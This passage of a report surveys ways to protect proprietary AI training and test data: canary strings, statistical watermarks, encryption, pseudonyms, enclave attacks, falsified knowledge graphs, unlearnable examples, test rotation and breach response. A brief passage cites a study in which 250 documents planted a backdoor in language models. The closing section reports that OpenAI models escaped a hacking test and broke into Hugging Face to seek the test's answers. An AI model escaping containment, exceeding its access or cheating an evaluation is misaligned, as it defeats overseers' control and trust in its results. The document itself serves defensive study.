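Test makers have also used canary strings to help developers recognise test questions and leave them out of training, but the practice never became general. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), BIG-bench carries a canary string, but the widely used tests ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU don't. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches the same string to its public files and its private questions. If a model reproduces the string although its developer never had the public files, the private questions must have leaked. It is hard to prove that a developer that collects text from the whole web never had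 those files, so a different string for the private questions would have been better.

Canary strings have a more basic weakness against theft. They look like gibberish, and a thief who sees the same gibberish in every task can delete it with one command. Later methods therefore hide the mark in ordinary wording. They build on a 2024 discovery about the hidden patterns that AI companies were already developing to identify text written by their models. Sander and colleagues found that a second model trained on such text picks up a faint version of the pattern, an effect they called radioactivity. An owner can use this effect to create a dataset watermark, by having a model rewrite the dataset with a secret pattern before anyone outside receives it.

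### Green words and the mathematics of the test

*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to add such a mark. The owner chooses a random number as a secret key. At each step of the rewriting, a program combines the key with the two preceding tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. For example, "checks" may be green and "verifies" red after "the nurse", but the colours may be swapped after "a nurse".

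The paraphrasing model is then biased towards green tokens, which in this experiment made each one about 55 times as likely relative to the red ones. If a green token and a red token fit equally well, the model almost always picks the green one. If a red token is 1,000 times as likely as any green alternative, it is still about 18 times as likely after the bias is applied, so the model usually keeps it and the sentence still makes sense. About half of the tokens in ordinary text are green by chance, and nobody without the key can tell which.

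A model that trains on the rewritten text becomes slightly more likely to choose green words itself. To test for this, the owner collects T of the model's predictions and counts the green ones, G. Without the mark, a share γ should be green, so the owner calculates

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The top line is the number of extra green tokens, and the bottom line is how much that number typically varies by luck. With T = 10,000, γ = 0.5 and 51.5 percent green tokens, G is 5,150 and

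z = (5,150 − 5,000) ÷ √2,500 = 150 ÷ 50 = 3.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the model never trained on the marked data. For z = 3 it is 0.00135, or about one in 740. It depends on the number of predictions as well as the share that are green. With only 1,000 predictions, 51.5 percent green gives a z of 0.95, which a model that never trained on the data would reach about one time in six.

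The formula treats the predictions as independent, like coin tosses, but predictions on real text aren't. If "the patient's blood" appears 200 times, the model always continues with "pressure", and "pressure" is green, the count rises by 200 on one piece of evidence. The owner should count each context only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in early trials that even this wasn't always enough, because a key can by chance mark as green many of the tokens that a particular model tends to predict on a particular set of documents.

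The researchers replaced the formula for the p-value with a ranking. The program draws 999,999 other keys at random, works out how green the same predictions would be under each, and ranks all million scores from highest to lowest. If the model wasn't trained on the marked data, the real key should be equally likely to land anywhere in the list. The p-value is the real key's rank divided by a million, so a rank of 500th gives 0.0005. The method can't give a p-value below one in a million, but that is low enough for most purposes.

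### How well the green mark survives training

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the mark on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Their dataset contained 1,500 documents about invented people and events, so the model could not have learned about them from other data. They divided the documents into 2 to 16 groups, marked each group with its own key, and mixed some of the groups into ordinary text. For comparison, they trained other models on the unmarked originals.

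In the first experiments, they fine-tuned an existing model on 131 million tokens. For the smallest groups, of about 94 documents each, the table shows how often each test gave a higher score to a model that had trained on a group than to one that hadn't. A useless test would get 50 percent.

| Readings of the marked documents | Share of all training text | Watermark test | Loss test |
|---|---|---|---|
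| 1 | 0.05% | 57% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 65% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.21% | 84% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.42% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 16 | 0.80% | 100% | 100% |

The watermark test works well after a model has trained on the data eight times, but the plain loss test hardly needs more than one pass. After one pass, the loss test could tell whether a single document was in the training data only about 60 percent of the time. The evidence became strong when it came from a whole collection, as in the OLMo experiment.

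The second set of experiments diluted the data much more, in training runs of about 10 billion tokens. One pass through half the documents made up 0.005 percent of the training text, and the watermark test did not distinguish the marked models from the unmarked ones. For models trained from scratch, the typical p-value fell to between one in 2,000 and one in 10,000 after eight passes, and the real key ranked first of the million keys after 16. The watermark was much harder to detect when training continued from an existing model. After 16 passes, the typical p-value was about one in 140 if the passes were spread evenly and one in 6,000 if they came in bursts.

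The loss test separated most of these models after a single reading. But each training schedule had only two marked models and two unmarked ones. A test that guessed at random would rank both marked models above both unmarked ones one time in six, so the loss test's near-perfect record is weaker evidence here than in the fine-tuning experiments, where the largest groups of trials had 96 cases of each kind.

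A set of 10,000 stolen expert tasks contains 50 million tokens, so one pass over it would give the test more text to detect than one pass in the 10-billion-token experiment, which covered only half a million tokens. A developer would also probably use expert tasks in a later, smaller stage of training, where other data would dilute them less. Published work hasn't tested either advantage at that size, so an owner shouldn't assume that one pass would be enough to detect the theft.

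A key can also cause false alarms. One of the two keys in the long runs gave high scores even on existing models that had never trained on marked text. The ranking produced the expected number of false alarms when averaged over many keys, but an owner uses only one, and an unlucky choice could lead the owner to accuse innocent developers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest testing keys on other models beforehand and keeping only those that give no unusual scores. The problem didn't appear in models trained from scratch, but few thieves will train from scratch if they can fine-tune a free model.

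The loss test was more accurate, but it requires exact token probabilities and a set of comparable documents that weren't used in training. The versions that use reference models also require enough knowledge of the suspect model to train similar ones. The watermark test needs neither the probabilities nor the comparison documents, but the owner has to mark the data before the theft. The owner then has to see the suspect model's first choice for the next token at thousands of places in the text. On a service that only answers questions, this could take one request per token, if the service allows it.

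### Marks that show up in ordinary answers

An owner can test more models if it only has to read their answers. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) presents a watermark for this kind of test. It uses 250 secret pairs of unrelated, fairly common words from the dataset, such as "below" and "prevent". A language model edits examples that contain one word of a pair, adding the other word or removing the first wherever this doesn't change the meaning. After three rounds of edits, the words in each pair occur together more often than they naturally would.

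To test a suspect model, Huang and colleagues asked it 20,000 times to write a question and measured how often each possible pair of words appeared together in the questions. Suppose 10 percent of all possible pairs appear together unusually often. About 25 of the 250 secret pairs should then do so by luck, and the chance that 40 or more would is roughly one in 500. This calculation holds for any model, because the owner drew the pairs at random and an innocent developer's model can't depend on that draw. In a check with 1,000 random keys on each of two unmarked models, false alarms occurred about as often as the calculation predicts, and usually a little less often.

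The method detected training in 58 of 60 trials at a p-value of 0.05. The trials covered four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 1,000 marked questions from one of three public tests. When Huang and colleagues mixed in other text until the marked questions were 3.3 percent of the total, they still detected the mark in all four models. At 0.7 percent, they detected it only in the two larger models. They did not test the method in pretraining.

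*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a method that also needs only the suspect model's answers. (It is unrelated to the system of the same name for marking agents' records.) A model rewrites the dataset with SynthID, Google DeepMind's text watermark, which picks words through a tournament between candidates, using a secret key to decide each round. The owner later asks the suspect model the dataset's questions and checks the answers for the watermark. TRACE scores only the words where several continuations were plausible, since the watermark can't change a word that was almost certain.

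The smallest p-value that Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported was below 10⁻¹⁷¹. They could still detect the mark when they had rewritten only half of the fine-tuning data, and after further training on 2.9 million unmarked examples. When a model was trained on two datasets marked with different keys, they could detect each dataset with its own key. An owner could therefore mark each supplier's copy with a separate key and later identify which copy a model was trained on.

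Those p-values can't be taken literally. In 12 tests on models that had not trained on marked data, none gave a false alarm, but six gave p-values of 0.98 or more. If the calculation were right, p-values from such models would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only about 2% would be that high. Like the formula for z above, the formula for these p-values assumes that words are independent, and this pattern suggests that the assumption fails. The errors made false alarms less likely here, but with another key they might make them more likely.

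Huang and colleagues also got much weaker results with TRACE than *Leave No Trace* reported. It detected training in 36 of 60 trials, with p-values typically between 0.001 and 0.25. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues used short multiple-choice questions, while the strongest results in *Leave No Trace* came from datasets with long written answers. Each team tested its own method on data that suited it. TRACE may do better on expert tasks with long model answers than it did in the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

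### SPECTRA and the choice of a threshold

*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes SPECTRA, a method developed at the bank JPMorgan that combines a rewritten dataset with a loss test. A large model writes ten paraphrases of each document, and a second model, the scoring model, measures how surprising each one is. The owner releases a paraphrase that is about as surprising as the original and keeps the original secret. To test a suspect model, the owner compares how surprising the released and secret versions are to it. If the released version is less surprising than the scoring model would predict, the suspect model has probably trained on it.

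Shetty and colleagues tested this on a small model with 410 million weights, trained on 500 marked documents from each of four sources and 5 billion other tokens. They report that each set was less than 0.001 percent of the training text, although 500 documents of the maximum length would be 0.005 percent. The p-values ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ to 2 × 10⁻¹². Of the other methods in this section, only the loss test with held-back documents has detected so little data in a comparable test after the model trained on it so few times.

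The results for the same model before it trained on the documents are less reassuring, with p-values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.59 and 0.003. If the p-values were accurate, at least three of the four would be 0.02 or lower only about once in 30,000 attempts. Something other than training on the documents must have lowered them, perhaps a difference between the suspect model and the scoring model. Shetty and colleagues avoid false accusations by requiring a p-value below 0.0001, and none of these four is that low. But four cases are too few to show that a model that never trained on the documents will always stay above that threshold, and a court or a rival's lawyer would be right to ask how they chose it.

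### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the owner has to see | Smallest share of training text detected | Harm to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss test with held-back documents | Token probabilities | 0.005%, in a few models | None |
| Green words | Next-token predictions | 0.04%, after eight readings | Rewrites everything |
| Word pairs | Answers | 0.7% in larger models, 3.3% in smaller ones | Edits some words |
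| TRACE | Answers | Half of a fine-tuning dataset | Rewrites everything |
| SPECTRA | Token probabilities | 0.005% or less | Rewrites everything |

The shares come from different models, datasets and numbers of readings, so small differences between them mean little. *Leave No Trace* doesn't report tests with shares below one half, and TRACE might work with smaller ones.

**Harm to the data.** Huang and colleagues used a language model to check whether questions from the MMLU test still had the same answer after marking. It classified 96 percent as having the same answer after the word-pair edits, compared with 82 percent after rewriting with green words and 84 percent with SynthID. Even at 96 percent, 400 of 10,000 tasks would need repair. Part of the gap arises because the word-pair method can use a stronger rewriting model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that models trained on rewritten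 data usually did about as well as those trained on the originals, but one model's answers to medical questions became clearly less similar to the reference answers. As with fingerprints, the owner can avoid harming its own models by training them on the unmarked originals.

**Resistance to rewriting.** Having a model reword the dataset can easily erase the green-word pattern, because each token's colour depends on the two tokens before it. Replacing one token changes the colour of that token and the next two at random, so replacing every third token erases the pattern. The word-pair mark doesn't depend on word order, and it survived when Huang and colleagues deleted or replaced 20 to 30 percent of the words. They didn't design it to survive a full rewrite, and they cite earlier work showing that no watermark can survive every possible rewrite.

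Rewriting also weakens loss tests. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned a model on original documents and then on paraphrases. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best test detected 12 to 20 percent of the originals but only 3 to 8 percent of the paraphrased documents. The model learned just as much from the paraphrases, so a thief loses little by rewriting. When fine-tuning adjusted all the model's weights, the tests still did clearly better than chance after paraphrasing, and an owner with thousands of held-back tasks might still detect the difference.

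Invented facts are harder to remove than wording. An owner could put 20 of them, such as the dose of a drug that doesn't exist, into the false tasks it adds to a supplier's copy. It would pick each answer at random from ten equally plausible values, and later ask the suspect model all 20 questions. A model that wasn't trained on that copy would get two right on average, and eight or more only about once in 2,400 tests. The test needs only the model's answers. But a model may not remember a fact that appears only once in its training data, so a low score wouldn't clear the developer.

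An owner of expert data can combine several methods. Holding back a random tenth of the tasks has little downside and leaves the rest unchanged. The owner can also use word pairs, or TRACE for long answers, to test services that hide their probabilities. The green-word test looks hard to justify for a small dataset, because it needs more access than word pairs or TRACE and did worse than the loss test in the best direct comparison.

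### What a positive result proves

A p-value of 0.001 means that an innocent model would produce a result at least this strong once in 1,000 tests, not that the developer is 99.9 percent likely to be guilty. If a company tests 50 innocent models with four suppliers' keys, it runs 200 tests, and about ten will flag a model at a threshold of 0.05. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 5 percent, the company has to lower the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 200, or 0.00025. The result of z = 3 in the earlier example would not meet that threshold. The company should also record its keys, questions and threshold before the first test, or it may be tempted to keep trying until something matches.

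A strong result shows that the model probably trained on the data, but not how the developer got it. The developer may have bought it from a broker who lied about its origin, or collected it from a website where the thief had posted it. An expert may have sold the same tasks to two customers. If the owner trained its own chatbot on the marked version, the chatbot's answers may carry a weak form of the mark, and another developer's model could pick it up by training on those answers, even if that developer never had the dataset. Investigators still need purchase records, access logs or witnesses to connect a model to a theft.

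A negative result is even weaker evidence than a positive one. The developer may have trained on the data only once, mixed it with a lot of other data, or rewritten it first. It may also have used the data without training a model on it, for example to learn which skills a rival was paying to improve, or, if the data was a private test set, to choose between finished models.

All of these tests also require the ability to query the model. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, or release only a later model that learned from it. The developer can also limit the number of requests or block an account that sends 20,000 similar ones. The dataset's owner can't examine a model that the developer keeps private unless the developer cooperates or a court orders it to allow a test.

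## Making a stolen copy less useful

The owner of a dataset may never get to test a thief's model, but it can arrange in advance for a stolen copy to be of little use. The thief may be unable to read the copy, tell whom it describes, or trust it, or the copy may soon go out of date.

### Encryption with the keys kept elsewhere

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key. Many companies keep their keys in a key service, a separate system with its own access list and log. A program encrypts each file with a data key, and the key service encrypts that data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The program can then store the encrypted data key beside the file. To read the file, a program sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks that the program has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it.

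Encryption keeps a thief from reading a stolen disk or a copy of a bucket's encrypted contents, but a thief with a stolen credential may still get everything, because many storage systems decrypt files automatically for any account allowed to read them. Encryption would not have protected Uber's driving-licence data from an intruder whose credentials also allowed decryption. An AI company should therefore grant permission to copy files separately from permission to decrypt them. A backup program, for example, needs permission to copy every compartment but not to decrypt any of them.

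The key service can also limit how many records each account decrypts. At 10,000 records an hour, decrypting a million takes 100 hours, or just over four days. The limit works only if each record or small batch has its own data key, because a single key for the whole file would unlock all million records after one request. Four days is much less than the 14-day median Mandiant found between a break-in and its discovery. To stretch the theft to 14 days, the company would have to allow fewer than 3,000 records an hour. Small datasets need far lower limits, like the 50 tasks a day in the earlier example.

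Encryption is harder to use when a program has to search the data. A system that answers questions from a database must first find the relevant records, and it can't compare a question with encrypted text in the ordinary way. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that decrypting much of a database for every question would be too slow. Some methods compute directly on encrypted data, but they also add a lot of work. Encryption is easier to use in training, because the program can decrypt each batch of data when loading it.

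### Pseudonyms and the details that remain

A company can replace each person's name or customer number with a pseudonym, such as "user 48213", and keep the table that links pseudonyms to people in a separate compartment. A thief who takes only the conversations then doesn't get the names. Notion's customers had some protection like this, since most of the stolen transcripts couldn't be traced to a particular customer. The pseudonyms should be random, because if a program computes them from email addresses with a public formula, a thief can run the same formula on a list of known addresses and look for matches.

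The text itself often identifies the person anyway. Suppose a transcript mentions that the user is a pharmacist in a city of 200,000 and has twins. If the city has 100 pharmacists and one in 50 has twins, only two people fit. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites an estimate that about 87 percent of Americans can be singled out by date of birth, sex and postcode alone.

Language models have made it much easier to identify people this way. In December 2025, Anthropic released a dataset from its interviews with professionals about how they use AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how AI agents could identify participants. *AgentDoxx* reports that another automated system identified 9 of 33 scientists, as well as users of Reddit and Hacker News on a large scale. A thief may not need to ask for names, because a model can infer someone's identity while analyzing the text for another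 purpose.

Removing names is still worthwhile, but the company also has to blur details that few people share. It can replace an exact age with a range or a town with a region. It can also give a customer a new pseudonym in each conversation, so that a thief can't connect the twins mentioned in one with the profession mentioned in another. This makes the data less useful to engineers. Pseudonyms should stay the same within a trace and change between traces, because the repair program described earlier needed consistent ones to tell whose records were whose.

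### Computing inside protected hardware

A program normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read the data from memory. Some processors can prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area for one program or one virtual machine. *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (2025) explains that AMD's version encrypts the virtual machine's memory, blocks access by the software that runs the host computer, and lets the virtual machine detect if the host rearranges that memory. Intel has a similar system.

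The key service can check the hardware before it releases a data key. The processor signs a statement of which program it is running, using a signing key that depends on a secret built into the chip. The service releases the data key only if the signature is genuine and the program is on its approved list. A customer could use this check to let a model host process its conversations while preventing the host's staff and the cloud provider's staff from reading them. However, the approved program can still leak data, and the arrangement doesn't suit expert tasks that people have to read.

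*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two 2025 attacks on processors that encrypt data in memory, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, someone inserts a small device between the computer's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets the attacker extract secrets. Both work because these processors always turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted output, so an observer can see when a value repeats and work out secrets from the pattern. Fixing this weakness means changing the hardware.

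Both attacks require physical access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre gives good protection against them. Physical security doesn't stop the software-only attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan server chips, then exploited weak access control to read the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. An attacker with that secret could sign false statements and get a key service to release data to an unprotected machine. *Memory Under Siege* (2025) describes how researchers have also inferred secrets from the way protected programs use shared parts of the processor. Protected hardware is a useful extra barrier against a curious administrator or an ordinary intruder, but a company shouldn't rely on it alone when sending a supplier its most sensitive data.

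### AURA: false facts that only the owner can remove

The false records that companies plant in suppliers' copies help to identify a leak, whereas AURA, the system in *Making Theft Useless*, adds enough false information to spoil the data. It protects a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things, such as "Titanic – directed by – James Cameron". When a user asks a question, a program finds the relevant facts in the graph and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Building Cyc, a famous early knowledge graph, cost an estimated $120 million, or about $5.71 per fact.

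AURA prepares the graph in four steps.

**Choosing where to add falsehoods.** AURA looks for the smallest set of items that touches every link. If a director made 20 films, choosing the director covers all 20 links. Finding the smallest set is slow in large graphs. An exact solver took 56 minutes for 150,000 items and failed to finish for 180,000. For larger graphs, AURA repeatedly picks the item with the highest score and removes it and its links. To score an item, AURA divides the item's number of links by each neighbour's number of links and adds up the results. This favours items that have many links and whose neighbours have few.

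AURA invents candidate false facts in two ways. First, a link-prediction program suggests likely links that the graph doesn't record, such as "Titanic – directed by – Martin Scorsese". Second, a language model names things that resemble a real item, and AURA gives each new item copies of all the real item's links. This produced "Sinking of the Lusitania – directed by – James Cameron". Some of the first method's "falsehoods" may be true, because people normally use link prediction to find true facts that a graph lacks, and AURA rejects only the recorded answer.

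To find the most harmful candidate for each chosen item, AURA asks test questions with and without each candidate and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. It keeps the candidate with the largest effect. Picking candidates at random instead made the damage 10 to 15 percent smaller.

The owner secretly labels every item and link in the graph as true or false, using a field with a dull name such as "remark" that contains an encrypted 0 for true or 1 for false. After each search, the owner's system decrypts the labels and discards the false facts before passing the rest to the language model. Each encryption must include a fresh random number. Otherwise the whole graph would contain only two different codes, and a thief could sort the facts by code and see which group made sense.

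Wang and colleagues tested AURA on four public datasets with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models. They took the questions that each model had answered correctly using the clean graph and counted how many it still got right using the stolen one.

| Dataset | True links in the graph | Correct answers the thief keeps | Owner's time per question, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA (films) | 134,741 | 4.5–5.3% | 3.33 s, 3.37 s |
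| WebQSP (general facts) | 5,787,473 | 4.6–5.0% | 4.20 s, 4.79 s |
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 310,116 | 5.1–5.7% | 3.34 s, 3.39 s |
| HotpotQA (from Wikipedia) | 413,921 | 4.4–4.7% | 3.36 s, 3.46 s |

The owner's answers always matched those from the clean graph but took 1 to 14 percent longer. The thief did slightly worse on questions that required several facts in a row. Microsoft's more elaborate search system helped the thief slightly, keeping up to 8.1 percent of the correct answers.

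These figures understate the stolen graph's usefulness. On MetaQA, 56.6 percent of the thief's "wrong" answers contained the right fact mixed with a false one. Asked for the genre of the film *Addicted*, the spoiled system answered thriller, drama and comedy, but only the first two were correct. Another 24.7 percent were entirely wrong, and in the remaining 18.7 percent the model declined to answer. If the same breakdown applies to the GPT-4o results, about 59 percent of the questions still produced an answer containing the right fact. A thief who can check answers against another source would find many of them useful.

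AURA also needs many false links. Wang and colleagues added 252,145 to MetaQA, so 65 percent of the links in the finished graph were false. They call the number of additions small because AURA keeps one candidate for each chosen item, but a single invented item can add dozens of copied links.

They then tried to clean the graph as a thief might. A search for items with an unusual pattern of links found 4.1 percent of the falsehoods, and a search for links that didn't fit their surroundings found 3.3 percent. Combining both kinds of evidence removed 5.5 percent. The best attempt used a model trained on the original clean graph, which a real thief wouldn't have, and removed 19.8 percent. After that cleaning, the thief kept 17.7 percent of the correct answers.

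The tests leave out some obvious attacks. An invented item copies all the links of a real one, so a thief could search for pairs with nearly identical links and ask a language model which of the two exists. Checking a fact is usually much easier than discovering it, and a model with web access can check thousands. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that a thief with enough experts to clean a valuable graph could build one instead. Their claim that private facts would be harder to check is more convincing, because those facts would not be in the model's training data or on the web.

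### Whether the idea works for training data

An owner could label expert tasks in the same way, mix in false ones, and have the training program discard the false ones. A thief without the key would train on all the tasks. But inventing thousands of convincing false tasks costs money, and a model may still learn the general skill from the true ones. Researchers have therefore looked for small changes to an example that stop a model from learning from it but still let a person use it. They call the changed examples "unlearnable examples".

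The idea began with pictures. A program adds a faint pattern to every photograph of a dog and a different one to every photograph of a cat. The patterns are easier to learn than the animals, so a model trained on these photographs learns the patterns instead and fails on ordinary photographs. A thief can process the pictures to weaken the pattern, change the training method to suppress it, or have a generative model redraw them without it. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) notes that processing takes little computing power but often fails against complex patterns, while redrawing restores the pictures well but is hard to do on a large scale. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a thief can more simply start from a model that has already learned what animals look like. They propose tying each pattern to a wrong label, which worked better against such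 models. CSIRO, an Australian research agency, claims in *New research could block AI learning from your online content* that its method sets a mathematical limit on what any model can learn from the protected data, even if the attacker adapts.

Text is harder to protect than images because, as *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) points out, a program can darken a pixel slightly but can't change a word slightly. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a language model to rewrite questions without changing their answers. The model produces four rewrites of each batch of questions, and a second model trains briefly on each rewrite before taking a short test on unaltered questions. The rewrite that causes the most errors earns the highest reward, with a penalty if the meaning or style changes too much. In one mathematics problem, the rewriting model inserted the hint "After locating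 the other endpoint", which gave the model training on it a shortcut in place of the reasoning.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on six public tests.

| Test | No training | Trained on the originals | Trained on the rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
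| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 51.7% |

Training on the rewrites left the model worse on average than before training, while older methods for text lowered the average by less than three points. But a thief who stole the mathematics problems would still get 78 percent of the benefit of the originals. The results also favour the defence, because they come from Qwen3-8B, the model Zhao and colleagues had used to develop the rewrites. The effect varied widely on other models. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 48.6 to 23.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, while Mistral-7B fell only from 77.6 to 76.3 percent on RACE.

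The rewrites withstood several attempts to undo them. Paraphrasing and removing punctuation didn't restore the data's value. A training method designed to resist changes like the rewrites helped the thief most. Diluting the rewrites with clean questions from a similar dataset barely helped. With only 20 percent of the data protected, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was still 40.8 percent, compared with 91.2 percent without protection. The protection was weaker when training adjusted all the model's weights, as a well-funded developer might do. A developer would also notice that its model had become worse at school science. The developer could then leave the dataset out, which would suit the owner, or have a much stronger model write new questions to fit the untouched answers.

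Some researchers have applied the same idea to a model's recorded reasoning, which rivals copy to train their own models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that paraphrasing the altered records made them even less useful to the copier, because it damaged their structure further. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) also found that an older paraphrasing program failed to remove the protection from its altered records. But this protection can make the records worse for honest readers too. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that an earlier method sometimes switched languages halfway through the reasoning, although the final answer was right. This would make the record harder for an engineer to use when looking for a fault.

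Neither approach helps when the recipient is supposed to train on the data. Cursor gave its agent traces to Fireworks for training, so spoiled traces would have been useless to Cursor too. For stored files, ordinary encryption is the better choice because it leaves a thief with nothing usable, rather than with data they could try to repair. Adding falsehoods is worth considering only for data that people or programs must be able to read at any time, such as a live knowledge graph.

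### When the falsehoods hurt the wrong people

The owner may train on its own false records by accident. AURA's filter makes no mistakes as long as the labels are there, but a program that converts the dataset into tokens may drop the "remark" field, and somebody may then add the unlabelled tokens to a training set. If an owner has 5,000 false tasks and loses the labels on 5 percent of them, the filter will miss 250. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off, on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and 250 documents were enough to plant it in every model. Ordinary false tasks should do much less harm than documents written as an attack, but the experiment shows that a few bad records can affect a model even when the training set is large.

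An owner who loses the labels showing which documents were planted is little better at finding them than the thief. *CleanBase* (2026) presents a program that finds planted documents in a question-answering database by looking for groups of similar documents. It can't detect them if there are only one or two per question, and it missed 96 percent on average when the attacker who planted them knew exactly how it worked. As with fingerprints, the safest approach is to train on a clean original and alter only the other copies.

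Honest people may also end up with a falsified copy, because thieves post data online, researchers download it, and chatbots quote it. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) describes how a journalist published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters, with himself in first place. Chatbots from OpenAI and Google were repeating it within about a day. Naming the wrong director for a film does little damage, but a wrong drug dose could kill someone, so owners should not falsify medical, legal or safety information, however valuable the dataset. They should also give auditors and other authorised recipients a clean copy or a way to filter out the false entries.

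The scheme also fails if the thief gets the key. Wang and colleagues assume the key stays secret, but the owner's question-answering system needs it for every search, so engineers may well put it in an environment variable on the same machine. The Fireworks intruder found customers' keys in environment variables. Decrypting one of AURA's labels takes 0.0095 milliseconds, so a thief with the key could check all 387,000 links in the MetaQA graph in about four seconds. The key service should hold the key and decrypt a limited number of labels for each account, although this adds some delay to every question.

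### Replacing tests and graders on a schedule

A private test is worth stealing only while its owner still uses it. Suppose a company has a test of 500 questions and replaces 125 of them every three months. A thief who takes the whole test has 75 percent of the current questions after three months, half after six and none after a year. If each new question costs $510, like the physicist's tasks described earlier, the company pays about $64,000 every three months. It can write the replacements in advance, but it should encrypt each batch with a separate key and decrypt it only when it is needed.

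Replacing test questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 60 percent this year and an older one scored 55 percent last year, the new questions may just be easier. The company can write a large pool of questions, divide it randomly into batches, and run a few older models on both the old and new batches to measure any difference in difficulty.

Replacing questions can also reveal a leak. Suppose a rival's model scores 80 percent on the 375 questions that remain and 60 percent on the 125 new ones. If the questions were assigned to batches at random, chance would typically produce a gap of four or five points, so a gap of 20 suggests that the model has seen the older questions. An owner can also give a retired test to models with different training cutoffs, as Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did with film and sports questions written in March 2024. A higher score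 from a newer model wouldn't prove a leak, though, because the model may be more capable or the answers may have since become public.

If a grader decides which models pass a private test, the company can change its hidden checks along with the questions, and a thief who has tuned a model to the old checks loses the advantage. Replacing a grader used for training protects much less, because the thief can keep training with the old one. The company can make a training grader less useful to steal by running it as a service that returns only scores and by generating fresh details for each attempt, such as a different stock list in a simulated shop. A thief who records a few thousand attempts would then have examples of the tasks but not the program that creates and grades new ones.

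## Responding in the first days after a theft

A company that discovers a theft won't have enough people to do all the urgent work at once. It should first cut off the thief's access and save the logs, because an intruder keeps copying data until stopped, and logs expire or disappear. It can then work out what the thief read and copied, search the stolen data for credentials and replace any it finds, and warn the people affected. Replacing data that has lost its value, such as a leaked test set, comes last because waiting a week does no further harm.

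### The order of work

After changing the password on a stolen account, the company often also has to end open sessions and revoke temporary keys, which may otherwise keep working until they expire. It should disconnect an affected machine from the network but leave it running, because switching it off erases its memory, which may contain the intruder's programs and keys.

Some investigators prefer to watch an intruder quietly for a while, because an intruder who loses one way in may switch to another that nobody has found. This can make sense when a thief is slowly copying something huge, but it is unwise for expert data, which a thief can take within minutes.

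The company next copies its logs to storage that the affected accounts can't reach and suspends automatic deletion. It should ask suppliers and cloud providers the same day to keep their logs too. An access log shows which files an account opened, and a network log shows how much data left. If an account opened 40 gigabytes of text but only 300 megabytes left the network, the thief can't have taken everything, although those 300 megabytes may hold more than a gigabyte of text if it was compressed. Where the logs have gaps, the company should assume that the thief took every file the affected accounts could open.

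The company should urgently search the stolen files for credentials, because a thief can use these to get into other systems, as Cursor's thief did. It should start by replacing the keys that allow someone to change data or open other data stores. It should also check how each key has been used since the theft, because the thief may have used it to create an account that will still work after the key is replaced.

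### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, took most of these steps after a July 2026 break-in. OpenAI (2026) later announced that its own models had escaped from the hacking test described earlier and broken in through the site's system for processing datasets to look for the test's answers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to the company's use of a language model to sort security alerts and its search for connections between them. According to the company's later technical report, as described in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several monitoring systems had produced warnings, but their priority stayed too low and nobody connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the company connected the alerts late. The activity began on Thursday 9 July and stopped on Monday 13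 July, after the security team cut network access. About two thirds of the recorded actions took place over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

After the intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to review, which would take one person about seven working weeks at a minute each. The company used language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days.

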